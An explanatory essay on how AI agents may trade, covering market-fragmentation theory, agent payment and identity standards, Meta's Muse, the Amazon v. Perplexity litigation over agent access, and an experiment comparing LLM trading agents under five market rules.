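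Suppose again that values run evenly from $1 to $3. With no competition from private search, the marketplace would earn the most by buying at $1.50 and selling at $2.50. As search gets easier, the marketplace keeps the same customers but has to offer them better prices. Even if every searcher found a partner at once, the marketplace's profit and margin would fall only by half, with the margin going from $1.00 to 50 cents. If AI agents made search effortless, Idem's model would predict a cheaper marketplace with as many users as before, alongside many private deals among less eager traders.

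### Large traders and the prices they move

Traders large enough to move prices, as the biggest AI companies would be in a market for chips, have shaped financial markets. American municipal and corporate bonds shifted toward over-the-counter trading, which Biais and Green, cited by Malamud and Rostek, attribute to the growing importance of institutional investors. The unravelling model predicts a shift in the opposite direction.

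*Market Fragmentation* (Chen and Duffie, 2020) explains why large traders might do better with several exchanges. In its model, each large trader starts with more or less of an asset than it wants, which is costly. They would all gain by trading toward the amounts they want, but each holds back to avoid moving the price against itself.

Suppose a company has 100 spare node-hours of computing time to sell on a single exchange where every node-hour sells at the same price, and each one sold lowers that price by 1 cent. Selling the hundredth reduces the company's revenue from the other 99 by 99 cents. If the company instead divides the sale equally among five exchanges, each has less trading, so each node-hour sold might lower the price there by 3 cents. But the twentieth node-hour sold on any one exchange lowers the price of only 19 others, which reduces revenue from them by 57 cents. The company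 therefore offers more in total, and the spare hours are more likely to reach someone who can use them.

Chen and Duffie find that this effect outweighs the loss of depth on each exchange. In their model, traders become too aggressive beyond a certain number of exchanges, but any number above one is still better than a single exchange. Large traders gain as a group because their holdings end up closer to what they want, and this gain doesn't depend on money flowing to them from smaller traders. Each exchange's price carries less information than a single central price would, so anyone watching only one venue learns less about the market, although all the prices together carry more.

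The model assumes that an order on one exchange can't depend on the price at another. AI agents that watched every venue and moved their orders within milliseconds might spread each sale's effect across all of them and undo some of the benefit. Chen and Duffie also leave out competition between exchanges and the profits that fast traders make from price differences, and they take no position on policy.

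Evidence from stock markets is mixed. American exchanges trade about one trillion shares a year. In early 2019 there were 13 exchanges, and five of them each handled more than a tenth of the volume. O'Hara and Ye, one of many teams whose results Chen and Duffie review, found faster execution and lower costs in more fragmented markets. Haslag and Ringgenberg found that fragmentation narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large firms' shares but widened it for small firms'. If GPU-hours follow the same pattern, splitting trade across venues might help the market for the most popular chips and hurt the market for rarer ones. Stock markets are also an imperfect guide because rules in the United States and Europe deliberately encouraged new exchanges, which hasn't happened in markets for AI agents' trade.

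Malamud and Rostek's case for splitting a market depends on traders differing in how much risk they can bear. On a central exchange, a risk-tolerant trader deals mostly with risk-averse traders, who change their orders only when the price changes a lot. The risk-tolerant trader therefore moves the price more than others do and trades less than it should, while the risk-averse traders keep too much of the risk they started with. Splitting the exchange into separate ones never reduces any trader's price impact, but it can still raise total welfare because it changes who shares which risks with whom. If all traders are equally risk-averse, the central exchange is best.

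The gains in this model go mainly to traders as a group, and some traders may lose. Malamud and Rostek also assume the market is already divided, so they show when a split would be useful but not that traders would choose one. Their argument fits the planned GPU futures better than GPU hours themselves, since futures exist to move risk between firms.

Large traders can also avoid moving the price without leaving the exchange entirely. Duffie and Zhu (2015), in *Size Discovery*, describe side sessions in which traders exchange large quantities at a frozen price. Markets for Treasury bonds, corporate bonds and credit default swaps (a form of insurance against a borrower's default) all have such sessions, and "dark pools" serve the same purpose in the stock market. According to *Augmenting Markets with Mechanisms*, the exchange itself becomes less deep when traders expect these sessions more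 often, which offsets the gains from the sessions. An exchange for computing time could face this trade-off if its biggest customers asked for private sessions.

### Buyers who compete for the same dealer

Fragmentation can also persist when it makes customers worse off. *Strategic Fragmented Markets* (Babus and Parlatore, 2021) models investors who choose a dealer before they know how much they will value an asset. Each dealer trades with its own customers, and then the dealers trade with each other.

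An investor's trades move the price less at a popular dealer. But if investors tend to agree about the asset's value, they all want to buy or all want to sell at the same time, so a popular dealer's customers compete for what that dealer can supply. When agreement is strong enough, investors accept a smaller market, where their trades move the price more, in order to have fewer rivals. This split is stable because no investor can do better by changing dealers alone, even though all investors would be better off in one central market. Dealers can gain from the split, but only if investors disagree enough.

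GPU buyers were in a similar position during the shortage of early 2026, when nearly every AI company wanted more chips at once. A buyer in such a market has good reason to build a relationship with a cloud provider that few others rely on, even if every buyer would prefer a large exchange. The model doesn't fit this case exactly, because its dealers start with no stock, while a cloud provider owns its machines.

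Customers in over-the-counter markets can end up using very few dealers. Babus and Parlatore cite findings that investors start about 80% of trading in American investment-grade corporate bonds by choosing which dealers to ask for a quote, and that the average investor used only six dealers in more than a decade. Swap customers also typically ask for quotes, even on electronic platforms. An AI agent could easily ask sixty dealers for a price, which might weaken this kind of fragmentation. Stronger competition between dealers could weaken it further, since in Babus and Parlatore's model the market stops being split as trading between dealers becomes perfectly competitive.

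### Goods that differ and partners who need trust

None of this explains how the manufacturer's agent should buy its report on suppliers. An exchange can rank bids for a GPU-hour because every hour of a given type is the same. A research agent that bids $40 may plan to do careful work or to summarize three news articles, and the buyer can't tell which before paying, and perhaps not even afterward.

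Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, studies trade between long-term partners who supply each other without a contract that a court would enforce. Either partner could cheat by taking without giving in return, but would then lose the relationship. The threat of that loss deters cheating less when a cheat can easily get the same things elsewhere.

The two ways of trading therefore undermine each other. When most people use the anonymous market, buyers and sellers are easy to find, so someone who cheats a regular partner loses little, and relationships break down. When most people rely on relationships, the market is thin and slow, which makes relationships more valuable and draws more people into them. Either system can last. Which one does depends on how many people used each at the start, so it may not be the better one. Kranton gives the example of Cairo, where people find jobs and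 housing through personal connections because it is hard to find them anonymously, and the widespread use of connections keeps it hard.

The theory might also help explain OTC markets, although Kranton doesn't apply it to them. If most holders of a bond deal through dealers they know, an exchange for that bond will have few orders, and anyone who tries it will go back to their dealer. Better technology alone wouldn't change this, because a large share of traders would have to switch to the exchange at the same time.

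By making trading partners easier to find, AI agents could help bilateral trade but also weaken the trust it depends on. Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders a report every week from the same research agent. The prospect of next week's order gives the seller a reason to do good work. But if the seller's agent can find a replacement customer in seconds, the seller loses little when poor work drives this one away.

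On the other hand, relationships in Kranton's model work best when one partner can meet many of the other's needs, and badly when each person needs many specialized goods. A human consultant who understands battery suppliers may know nothing about tax law. A research agent built on a general-purpose model could cover both, so a firm might buy most of its research from one seller. Over time that seller would also learn the firm's data and preferences, which a new seller would have to learn again.

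Reputation can keep sellers honest without long relationships, because a seller who cheats loses future customers as well as the present one. Shahidi and colleagues expect identity checks, verified credentials and reputation systems to make many more kinds of deal possible, including negotiations over purchases once too small to negotiate. Someone would have to keep those records, so buyers and sellers of research reports could still set prices bilaterally while depending on a central register of who had done good work.

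Trust matters less for computing time, at least where an exchange holds the buyer's money and reserves the seller's machines. It still matters in private deals, such as when a buyer wants credit or needs a guarantee that a large cluster will run for a month without failures.

### What cheap negotiation changes

Standard models of bargaining assume both sides want to finish quickly, because haggling takes up people's time. Agents have less reason to hurry. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, agents start negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026. If agents did the haggling, listed prices would lose much of their advantage, because they would no longer save people as much time.

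Agents may also make goods less uniform. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to offer more customized products once agents can find and describe them cheaply. That would leave fewer goods uniform enough to trade on an exchange. A buyer of computing time could ask for a particular mix of chips, a particular network and a start on Tuesday night, and each added condition would reduce the number of other traders buying or selling the same thing. However, a buyer whose agent bids for several types of chip at once adds a bidder to the market for each.

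Easier search doesn't necessarily lead everyone to the same price. Many economists predicted that the internet would have this effect, and they were largely wrong. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as search became faster, so they still didn't search enough. Agents would remove that obstacle, but sellers also made prices harder to compare, and better matching helped buyers find products that suited them closely, for which they would pay more. Agents will probably narrow the range of prices for a standard GPU-hour, but they could widen it for custom research, because each report would suit its buyer better and have fewer close substitutes.

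Bilateral dealing also lets buyers hide who they are. Shahidi and colleagues recall that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers couldn't raise their prices because the buyer was Disney. Agents could cheaply give ordinary buyers the same anonymity, leaving sellers with one less clue to how eager a buyer is.

Congestion may be the most serious problem for bilateral trade. An agent that can contact ten sellers for almost nothing can contact ten thousand, and the recipients have to deal with the messages. Shahidi and colleagues describe this in hiring, where AI-written applications flood employers and make it harder to choose well. Similarly, a request for a research report could draw thousands of polished proposals, most of them from agents that sent the same proposal everywhere. Shahidi and colleagues suggest remedies that include charging for each message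 or limiting the number. A single seller can charge a fee for messages to its own inbox, as websites already can through Cloudflare's "pay-per-crawl" service, which charges AI agents for access. But a market-wide limit on how many proposals an agent may send requires someone to count them all, which amounts to a central function.

Congestion can also drive trade away from the center, and Peivandi and Vohra mention it as one of the standard explanations for fragmentation. As a market gets busier, offers take longer to process and prices may change in the meantime, so some traders deal early and elsewhere. Whether this applies to agents depends on how much of the evaluation still needs a person. Agents can compare GPU quotes almost instantly, but a purchasing manager who wants to read the best five research proposals can't go much faster than before.

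Shahidi and colleagues also think agents could make central matching work for goods that differ, through deferred acceptance, a procedure David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each buyer first proposes to its favourite seller. Every seller keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the others, and rejected buyers propose to the next seller on their lists, until each buyer has a provisional match or no sellers left to approach. No buyer and seller then prefer each other to their partners, so no pair has a reason to leave. Buyers also do best by reporting their true preferences.

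Deferred acceptance requires every participant to rank all the alternatives. Few people would rank a thousand research firms, so most matching platforms recommend options instead. An agent could infer the ranking from its principal's past choices and a paragraph of instructions. The procedure could then work for the report on suppliers, where quality and fit matter more than a small difference in price. But its basic form doesn't set prices, so matching would be centralized while the parties still had to agree on payment or accept terms fixed beforehand.

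### Whether bargaining can reach the exchange price

The economist Douglas Gale did much to develop the idea of "frictionless" bargaining, in which traders reach the exchange price without an exchange. This requires very many traders, infinite patience, anonymity and certainty about total supply and demand. If traders lack either infinite patience or that certainty, bargaining can't reproduce the exchange price exactly. They would probably settle for getting close, so it matters how far AI agents would meet each condition.

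Agents let each trader reach many more counterparties, but they don't add to the number of principals. A thousand purchasing agents working for five AI companies still represent five buyers, and their combined orders would move the price of chips as much as if the companies bought directly. The number of traders may not matter in some settings. *Walrasian Bargaining* gives conditions under which two people who take turns proposing a price reach the competitive outcome as they become very patient. But each of them knows everything about the other's preferences, and a buyer's agent would try to hide the buyer's preferences.

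An agent loses little by waiting indefinitely, but its principal may need the machines by Monday, and the seller can't store unused machine hours. Starting earlier helps only if the principal knows early enough what it will need. Someone who wants a research report for a decision next year can wait more easily than someone whose model is already in training.

Certainty about total demand seems furthest away. Agents might forecast demand better than people do and share news faster, but they can't foresee every new product that will need chips.

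The anonymity condition is the one most likely to conflict with other goals. *Sequential Bargaining as a Noncooperative Foundation for Walrasian Equilibrium* (McLennan and Sonnenschein, 1991) generalizes Gale's approach and shows that the result depends on traders being unable to observe how their partners behaved in the past. Traders who can observe this can treat each partner differently, for example by refusing to deal with a seller that once gave someone else a discount. Such threats can keep prices away from the competitive level. Agents could keep and share far more detailed histories than human traders do, and the manufacturer would want them to, because a seller's record is the best guide to the quality of its next report. Buyers of GPU-hours have less use for such histories, so a market for standard computing time could keep its traders anonymous and rely on deposits to protect them.

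## The case that platforms and payment networks will become the centre

Two agents that negotiate a price privately may still need a platform's permission to meet and a payment company to move the money. A few firms could therefore control access, identity and payment while thousands of sellers still set their own prices. Amazon already works much like this for human shoppers. According to Rothschild and colleagues, it makes sellers follow its formats and policies, has shoppers search and pay through its own pages, ranks the results and charges referral fees.

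AI agents could undermine that position. Platforms are valuable partly because they put every offer into the same format, but an agent that can question each seller's agent in plain language doesn't need a shared format. Rothschild and colleagues write that agents could in principle make such intermediaries unnecessary, though they expect many to survive because buyers still want someone to find sellers, check them and resolve problems when a deal goes wrong. The surviving platforms would compete harder and might earn less, because an agent can move to a rival with almost no effort from its user.

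### Walled gardens and an open web of agents

Language models have largely solved the technical problem of getting agents to talk to each other, but firms still decide whether to let them. Rothschild and colleagues call it an "agentic walled garden" when a firm gives people a free assistant but restricts which other agents it may deal with, much as an app store owner decides which programs to carry. Meta built a small one in March 2025, when it offered businesses free service agents for their Facebook and Instagram pages and let only users of those platforms reach the agents. Apple, Google and Microsoft have enough users to do the same on a larger scale, and OpenAI and Anthropic could build marketplaces around their assistants.

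The manufacturer in the previous section has an agent looking for a report on shaky suppliers. Inside a walled garden, that agent can hire only the research agents that the owner has admitted. The owner can keep out frauds, rate the agents it admits and insure the manufacturer against their mistakes, which helps a buyer that can't judge the report itself. But a research agent that the owner turns away loses every customer inside, so the owner can charge a great deal for admission. Rothschild and colleagues also worry that several gardens would divide people's lives awkwardly, because someone's work assistant and home assistant might be unable to coordinate.

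The alternative is an open "web of agents", in which any agent can deal with any other. Assistants would act like web browsers and service agents like websites. Rothschild and colleagues expect this to bring more competition and innovation, but companies and governments would have to agree on standards, and somebody would have to help agents find each other and tell which ones to trust.

Those jobs could create a new centre. An agent could read offers from a thousand research firms, but if it reads only the fifty that a popular directory returns, the directory's owner can sell places on the list. Rothschild and colleagues think paid ranking is very likely wherever one discovery service dominates, even on an open web. They also expect honest feedback from people to become scarcer and more valuable than people's attention. A service with many users would collect more feedback, rank sellers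 better and attract more users, which could keep it dominant even though users can easily leave.

Early open standards don't determine who ends up in control. Rothschild and colleagues point out that digital commerce was becoming less centralized in the late 1990s, as the early internet portals declined, and that few people then could have foreseen today's platforms.

### How agents pay and identify themselves

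The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets a program pay for something on the web without opening an account. Aldridge explains how it works. Suppose the manufacturer's agent wants one supplier's payment history, and a data seller charges 5 cents for it.

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the file.
2. The server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and lists its terms. The web has had this code for decades, but hardly anyone used it.
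3. The agent signs a payment of 5 cents in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value, and repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
4. A service called a facilitator checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. The server then sends the file.

With x402, the seller sets a price and the buyer accepts or declines it, so x402 doesn't bring different sellers' prices together. But it makes very small purchases practical. Rothschild and colleagues expect agents to make many of these, for example by paying for each use of a music service instead of subscribing to two. They also expect more one-off deals and fewer lasting relationships between customers and businesses. If they are right, buyers will have less of the protection that Kranton found in repeated dealing, and will have a greater need for someone else's records to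 judge whom to trust.

ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025, would put such records on a blockchain. It has separate registers for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent validators' checks of the agents' work. The manufacturer's agent could consult these without going through any platform. However, a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many clients, could fill the feedback register with false praise, so the feedback is of little use unless someone establishes who the clients are.

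Standards from larger companies stay closer to ordinary card payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, deals mainly with proof of consent. A user who is present signs the final basket and price, while one who will be away signs instructions beforehand, such as a price limit, which the agent shows to the shop. If the user later disputes the purchase, the signed record is evidence of what they agreed to.

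The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the same month, covers the checkout itself. The assistant sends the order to the shop, the shop returns a total with tax and delivery, and the user confirms it. The assistant then passes on a payment token that works only for that shop and only up to a set amount, though the shop can still refuse the order.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell approved agents from other bots. The agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, and the shop checks the signature against a published key. Mastercard's Agent Pay program goes further by requiring agents to register with the network and pass its checks before they can pay. Of all these designs, Mastercard's comes closest to a single point of control over agents, because the company that moves the money also decides which agents may spend it.

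A common standard reduces the number of connections that have to be built. If 1,000 agents each needed their own connection to 500 services, that would take 500,000 connections. With a shared standard, each agent and each service adapts once, which makes 1,500 adaptations. Aldridge makes this point about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 to let agents find and use outside tools and data. But a common standard doesn't require a company in the middle. Anthropic has since given MCP to a foundation that it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Payment is more likely to centralize around companies, because someone has to hold the money, cover fraud losses and handle refunds, and a shopper gains little from a payment method that few shops accept.

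The card standards don't allocate scarce goods, a gap Aldridge also found in MCP, x402 and ERC-8004. In one of Aldridge's simulations, ten shopping agents compete for ten pairs of headphones, each a different model. Even if every agent could reach the shop, prove its identity and pay, there would be no rule for who gets the best pair. The shop would probably sell to whoever asks first, which favours the fastest agent over the one whose user would benefit most.

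Aldridge proposes a rule under which each agent reports how much its user cares about features such as battery life and sound quality, and a program then assigns the goods. In 100 simulated markets, about 16% of agents did worse under this rule than they could expect from a random draw, compared with about half under the random draw itself. Agents could still gain by misreporting what their users want, so the rule isn't ready for a market where money is at stake. Until a venue adopts such a rule, the standards centralize parts of identity and payment but not prices or matching.

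### What Muse buys, and how it pays

Meta released Muse, its personal agent, in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's Muse works on a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that this is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs in Meta's cloud. Muse asks its user before spending money.

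Stripe handles payment through Link, its digital wallet. At businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with the method the user has saved in the wallet. Elsewhere, Link issues a virtual card that works only once, for the purchase the user approved, so a thief can't use the number afterwards.

The single-use card matters for the forecast because shops can accept it without agreeing to anything, adopting a new protocol or running an agent of their own. A payment company can therefore gather agents' spending from shops that have never thought about agents. It can see purchases at all of these shops, while each shop sees only its own, but the shops still set the prices.

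Muse can pay through Link at the more than one million businesses that Stripe says accept it. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* reports that an inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths. Neither report shows how often people buy things through Muse.

These are also purchases from shops, where only the buyer uses an agent, so Muse is better evidence that payments for shopping can centralize than that payments between agents will. Anthropic's office market is closer to the trade that theories of exchanges and bargaining describe, but it was a small experiment.

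### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that can pay still can't buy from a shop that blocks it. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI startup Perplexity has tested how far a platform can go in shutting agents out.

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into its store, and it objected again afterwards. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity had agreed about a year earlier to keep its agents off Amazon, but began using them there again with Comet.

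Much of the dispute concerned the "user-agent string", a line of text that browsers send to websites to identify the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant while still serving Comet's human users.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, supported its case. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with it, and that the company breaks the law if it continues to access the platform after receiving a cease-and-desist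 letter.

On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from customers' accounts while the case was under way. Chesney had called the decision close at the hearing, but found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered an appeal.

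On August 4 a panel of three judges threw out the injunction. Circuit Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, based the decision on how information travels. Comet runs on the user's computer. It requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends the page to that computer. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers.

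The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or a company, which ruled out the Assistant because it is a tool. The panel then found that Perplexity had not used the tool to get into Amazon's computers, because the user had entered them with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry by Perplexity. The California claim failed for the same reason.

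Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon replied that, unlike Safari, the Assistant acts autonomously, and that Perplexity's servers direct it. The panel thought that no earlier case quite fitted. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that the defendant accessed Facebook and focused on whether the defendant had permission.

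Smith also gave weight to a rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and on Amazon's reading, a shopper who asked the Assistant to buy detergent could be guilty of helping Perplexity break into Amazon's computers. The judges doubted that Congress intended that result.

The ruling is narrow, covering only whether Amazon was likely to win under two hacking laws on the evidence so far. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law or on other facts, such as exercising more control over the Assistant. Amazon can also still regulate access through its terms of service with customers, according to a footnote. Rijo (2026) goes further than the judges did in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, introducing the result as agent traffic that no statute lets retailers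 bar. The law firm Cooley is more careful in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, warning developers that agents face greater legal risk if they don't pass their traffic through the user's computer.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and has described Perplexity's tool as "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

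Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if the statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the August decision depends on that fact.

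### What Amazon can still do to keep agents out

Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, the evening before it filed the new complaint. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had declined. Users who sent Muse to the store then saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

| Amazon's means of exclusion | Against Perplexity's Comet | Against Meta's Muse |
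|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | Unlikely to succeed on the facts the Ninth Circuit considered | Open, and perhaps stronger, because Muse contacts Amazon from Meta's cloud |
| Contract law | Open: Amazon relies on it in the amended complaint | Open: Amazon's notice cites its Conditions of Use |
| Technical blocking | Difficult if Comet looks like an ordinary browser | In use since September 20 |

Amazon managed to block Muse, although it says Muse doesn't identify itself either. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, which may help, since requests from there are probably easier to recognize than requests from millions of homes. Technical blocks don't always last, though. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race in which websites look for signs of automation, such as inhuman speed, and developers soon find ways to hide them.

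Websites can also ask agents to stay away. Amazon has done this with several of OpenAI's crawlers in its robots.txt file, where a site states which bots it will accept. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it. Amazon may block more agents, since TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that it plans to shut out Google's and OpenAI's too.

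The August ruling weakens Amazon mainly by removing an easy and frightening threat. Under *Power Ventures*, a platform could send a developer one letter and then accuse it of breaking a federal hacking law. Contract law is harder to use because Amazon's customers are the ones who agreed to its terms, and a shop that sues or bans its customers loses their business. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that if websites rely more on contract terms, people could unknowingly face serious legal exposure just because they didn't check whether they had permission to visit a site.

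The ruling also encourages developers to run agents on the user's machine, where they are safer from hacking claims than in the cloud, and to avoid having them identify themselves, which makes them easier to block. Both incentives make it less likely that identity will centralize. A shop that wants agents to identify themselves may have to offer something in return, such as a faster checkout.

Payment networks have a better bargaining position because an agent has to pay somehow. But even Mastercard's registration rule has a gap. If an agent types its user's ordinary card number into an ordinary checkout form, the network may be unable to tell that an agent made the purchase.

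Even if shops lost the power to keep assistants out, control over access could remain centralized, in the hands of the companies that supply the assistants. If Amazon had to admit every assistant, shoppers could compare its prices with other shops' more easily, but the company that supplies an assistant would choose which shops the assistant checks. Meta could then charge sellers for a place in Muse's suggestions, much as Amazon now charges for a place in its search results.

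### Who should decide which agents get in

Amazon justifies exclusion partly on quality. Its witnesses said that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, so customers could have a worse experience and blame Amazon. Amazon similarly says that Muse bypasses the personalized parts of its pages and shows people products without considering their shopping history. The Ninth Circuit found the argument about the Assistant weak, because the harm was abstract and customers who had chosen to use the Assistant might not blame Amazon.

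Security is a more serious reason. An agent with access to a customer's account can see orders and addresses and spend money, so an attacker who hijacks it can do the same. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps passwords and payment methods in secure storage, and that Muse can use them without seeing them.

Amazon's evidence on security in the Perplexity case was weak. According to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon. Perplexity also said it had fixed the problems. The panel's view of this evidence doesn't show that shopping agents are safe, and a platform with evidence of stolen accounts would have a much stronger case.

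These reasons are hard to separate from commercial motives. SiliconANGLE suggests that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising if software browses in place of shoppers. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants. It says publicly that outside services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. That comparison fits Muse, which Meta offers as a service across many shops, better than it fits a browser on someone's own computer.

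Pattison and colleagues want the public to decide these questions, instead of leaving them to lawsuits and a technical contest between platforms and developers. In July 2026, before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, they proposed three principles.

Pattison and colleagues' principle of *delegation* is that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The agent doesn't need a right of its own, because the user is exercising theirs through it. One objection is that platforms can forbid customers to lend their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for the service, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. This is true of the agent but less clearly true of the company behind it. Meta, for example, gains from Muse's purchases and competes with Amazon for advertisers. Pattison and colleagues partly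 address this by saying that an agent which also collects training data for its maker has gone beyond what the user authorized.

*Transparency* would apply to both platforms and agents. Platforms would have to say which agents they block or slow down, and why, so that users could choose another platform. Agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for. But where a person could browse anonymously, an agent would only have to show that someone had authorized it.

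*Proportional restriction* means a platform could limit agents only to deal with a concrete risk, and only by the least restrictive means that works. Valid reasons would include fraud, server costs and other people's privacy, but not protecting the platform's own agent from competition. Pattison and colleagues are less certain about advertising revenue but lean towards excluding it, since people can already use ad blockers.

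Under these principles, Amazon could reasonably complain that Muse doesn't identify itself. It would probably have to demand identification, and could block Muse only if that failed or if the risk to customers' accounts turned out to be real. The loss of personalized pages would be a poor reason for a ban, because customers chose to send an agent.

Platforms can also argue that they built and own their servers, and that American law imposes no general duty to help competitors, as the Supreme Court affirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. Pattison and colleagues accept that existing competition law is therefore unlikely to open platforms to agents, so they argue for new law. They think the Federal Trade Commission could already act against platforms that block agents secretly, because the secrecy might mislead customers deciding what to subscribe to. Courts have recently struck down major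 commission rules, so a general right of access would have to come from legislatures. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft on agents' access, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026.

Heavy traffic is a legitimate reason for limits, even in this scheme. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Volume can overwhelm people as well as servers. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia pages, and the volunteers who review changes banned it. Hundreds of such agents might be more than the volunteers could manage. A platform could charge agents or cap their requests, which would cover its costs without shutting out every agent.

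The same dispute is spreading to business software. Firms keep customer lists, invoices and project files with outside software companies, and some of those companies have begun to block agents. If the manufacturer kept its supplier records in such a system, its own agent might be unable to read them. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that access to websites may turn out to matter much less than these larger markets.

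Any right of access for agents would also depend on telling them apart from scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk to train AI models. By one estimate that Pattison and colleagues cite, training scrapers produced as much as 32 times the traffic of users' agents at the peak in 2025. If a scraper could pass as a shopper's agent, platforms would have good reason to block both. To prevent this, Pattison and colleagues propose extending the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another, so that an agent could prove who authorized it. Somebody would have to issue agents' credentials and revoke them if the agents misbehave, so even an open web might need a few widely trusted organizations to vouch for agents.

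## Do AI agents trade better on an exchange than by bargaining?

The theorems about exchanges and bargaining assume that traders make no mistakes in pursuing their own interests. AI agents make mistakes, so researchers have begun to run small markets in which language models trade. The most direct comparison is *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin 2026), in which the same agents traded the same good under five sets of rules.

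### One market under five sets of rules

Chupilkin's market resembles the earlier one with eight GPU traders. Four buyers would pay up to 100, 90, 70 and 50 for one unit, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. They can gain at most 120 in total, by making three trades, and any price from 65 to 70 clears the market. Each agent knows its own value or cost and sees what happened in earlier periods.

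- In a call market, every agent submits one sealed bid or ask, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time in random order. Each can accept an open offer, post one of its own, or pass.
- In a posted-offer market, each seller names a price and the buyers choose among them.
- In a posted-bid market, each buyer names a price and the sellers choose.
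- In bilateral bargaining, software pairs each buyer with a random seller. Both make one proposal, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

The first two are forms of exchange, while the posted-offer market is closest to a platform. Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods each for every combination of model and rules, for a total of 1,000 market-periods. The table shows the percentage of possible gains the agents achieved.

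| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted-offer market | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted-bid market | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

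The call market beat bargaining with all four models. The continuous double auction beat bargaining with three of them, but Gemini's agents did far worse in it than in bargaining. Whether an exchange beats bargaining can therefore depend on the kind of exchange.

Some of the loss in bargaining comes from the random pairing, as in the earlier example with six traders. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade had made one, the agents would have achieved only 84% of the possible gains on average. Pairing therefore explains 16 of the 44 percentage points lost in bargaining. The other 28 points were lost when pairs could have gained from a trade but named prices that didn't meet. Gemini's agents achieved nearly all the gains their pairings allowed, while Claude's achieved about 40% of them.

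Even perfectly strategic traders would miss some deals in this game. When values are evenly spread, as in the theoretical version described earlier, they lose about 16% of the possible gains. Chupilkin's agents lost about a third, so more skilful agents could probably recover some of that loss without an exchange.

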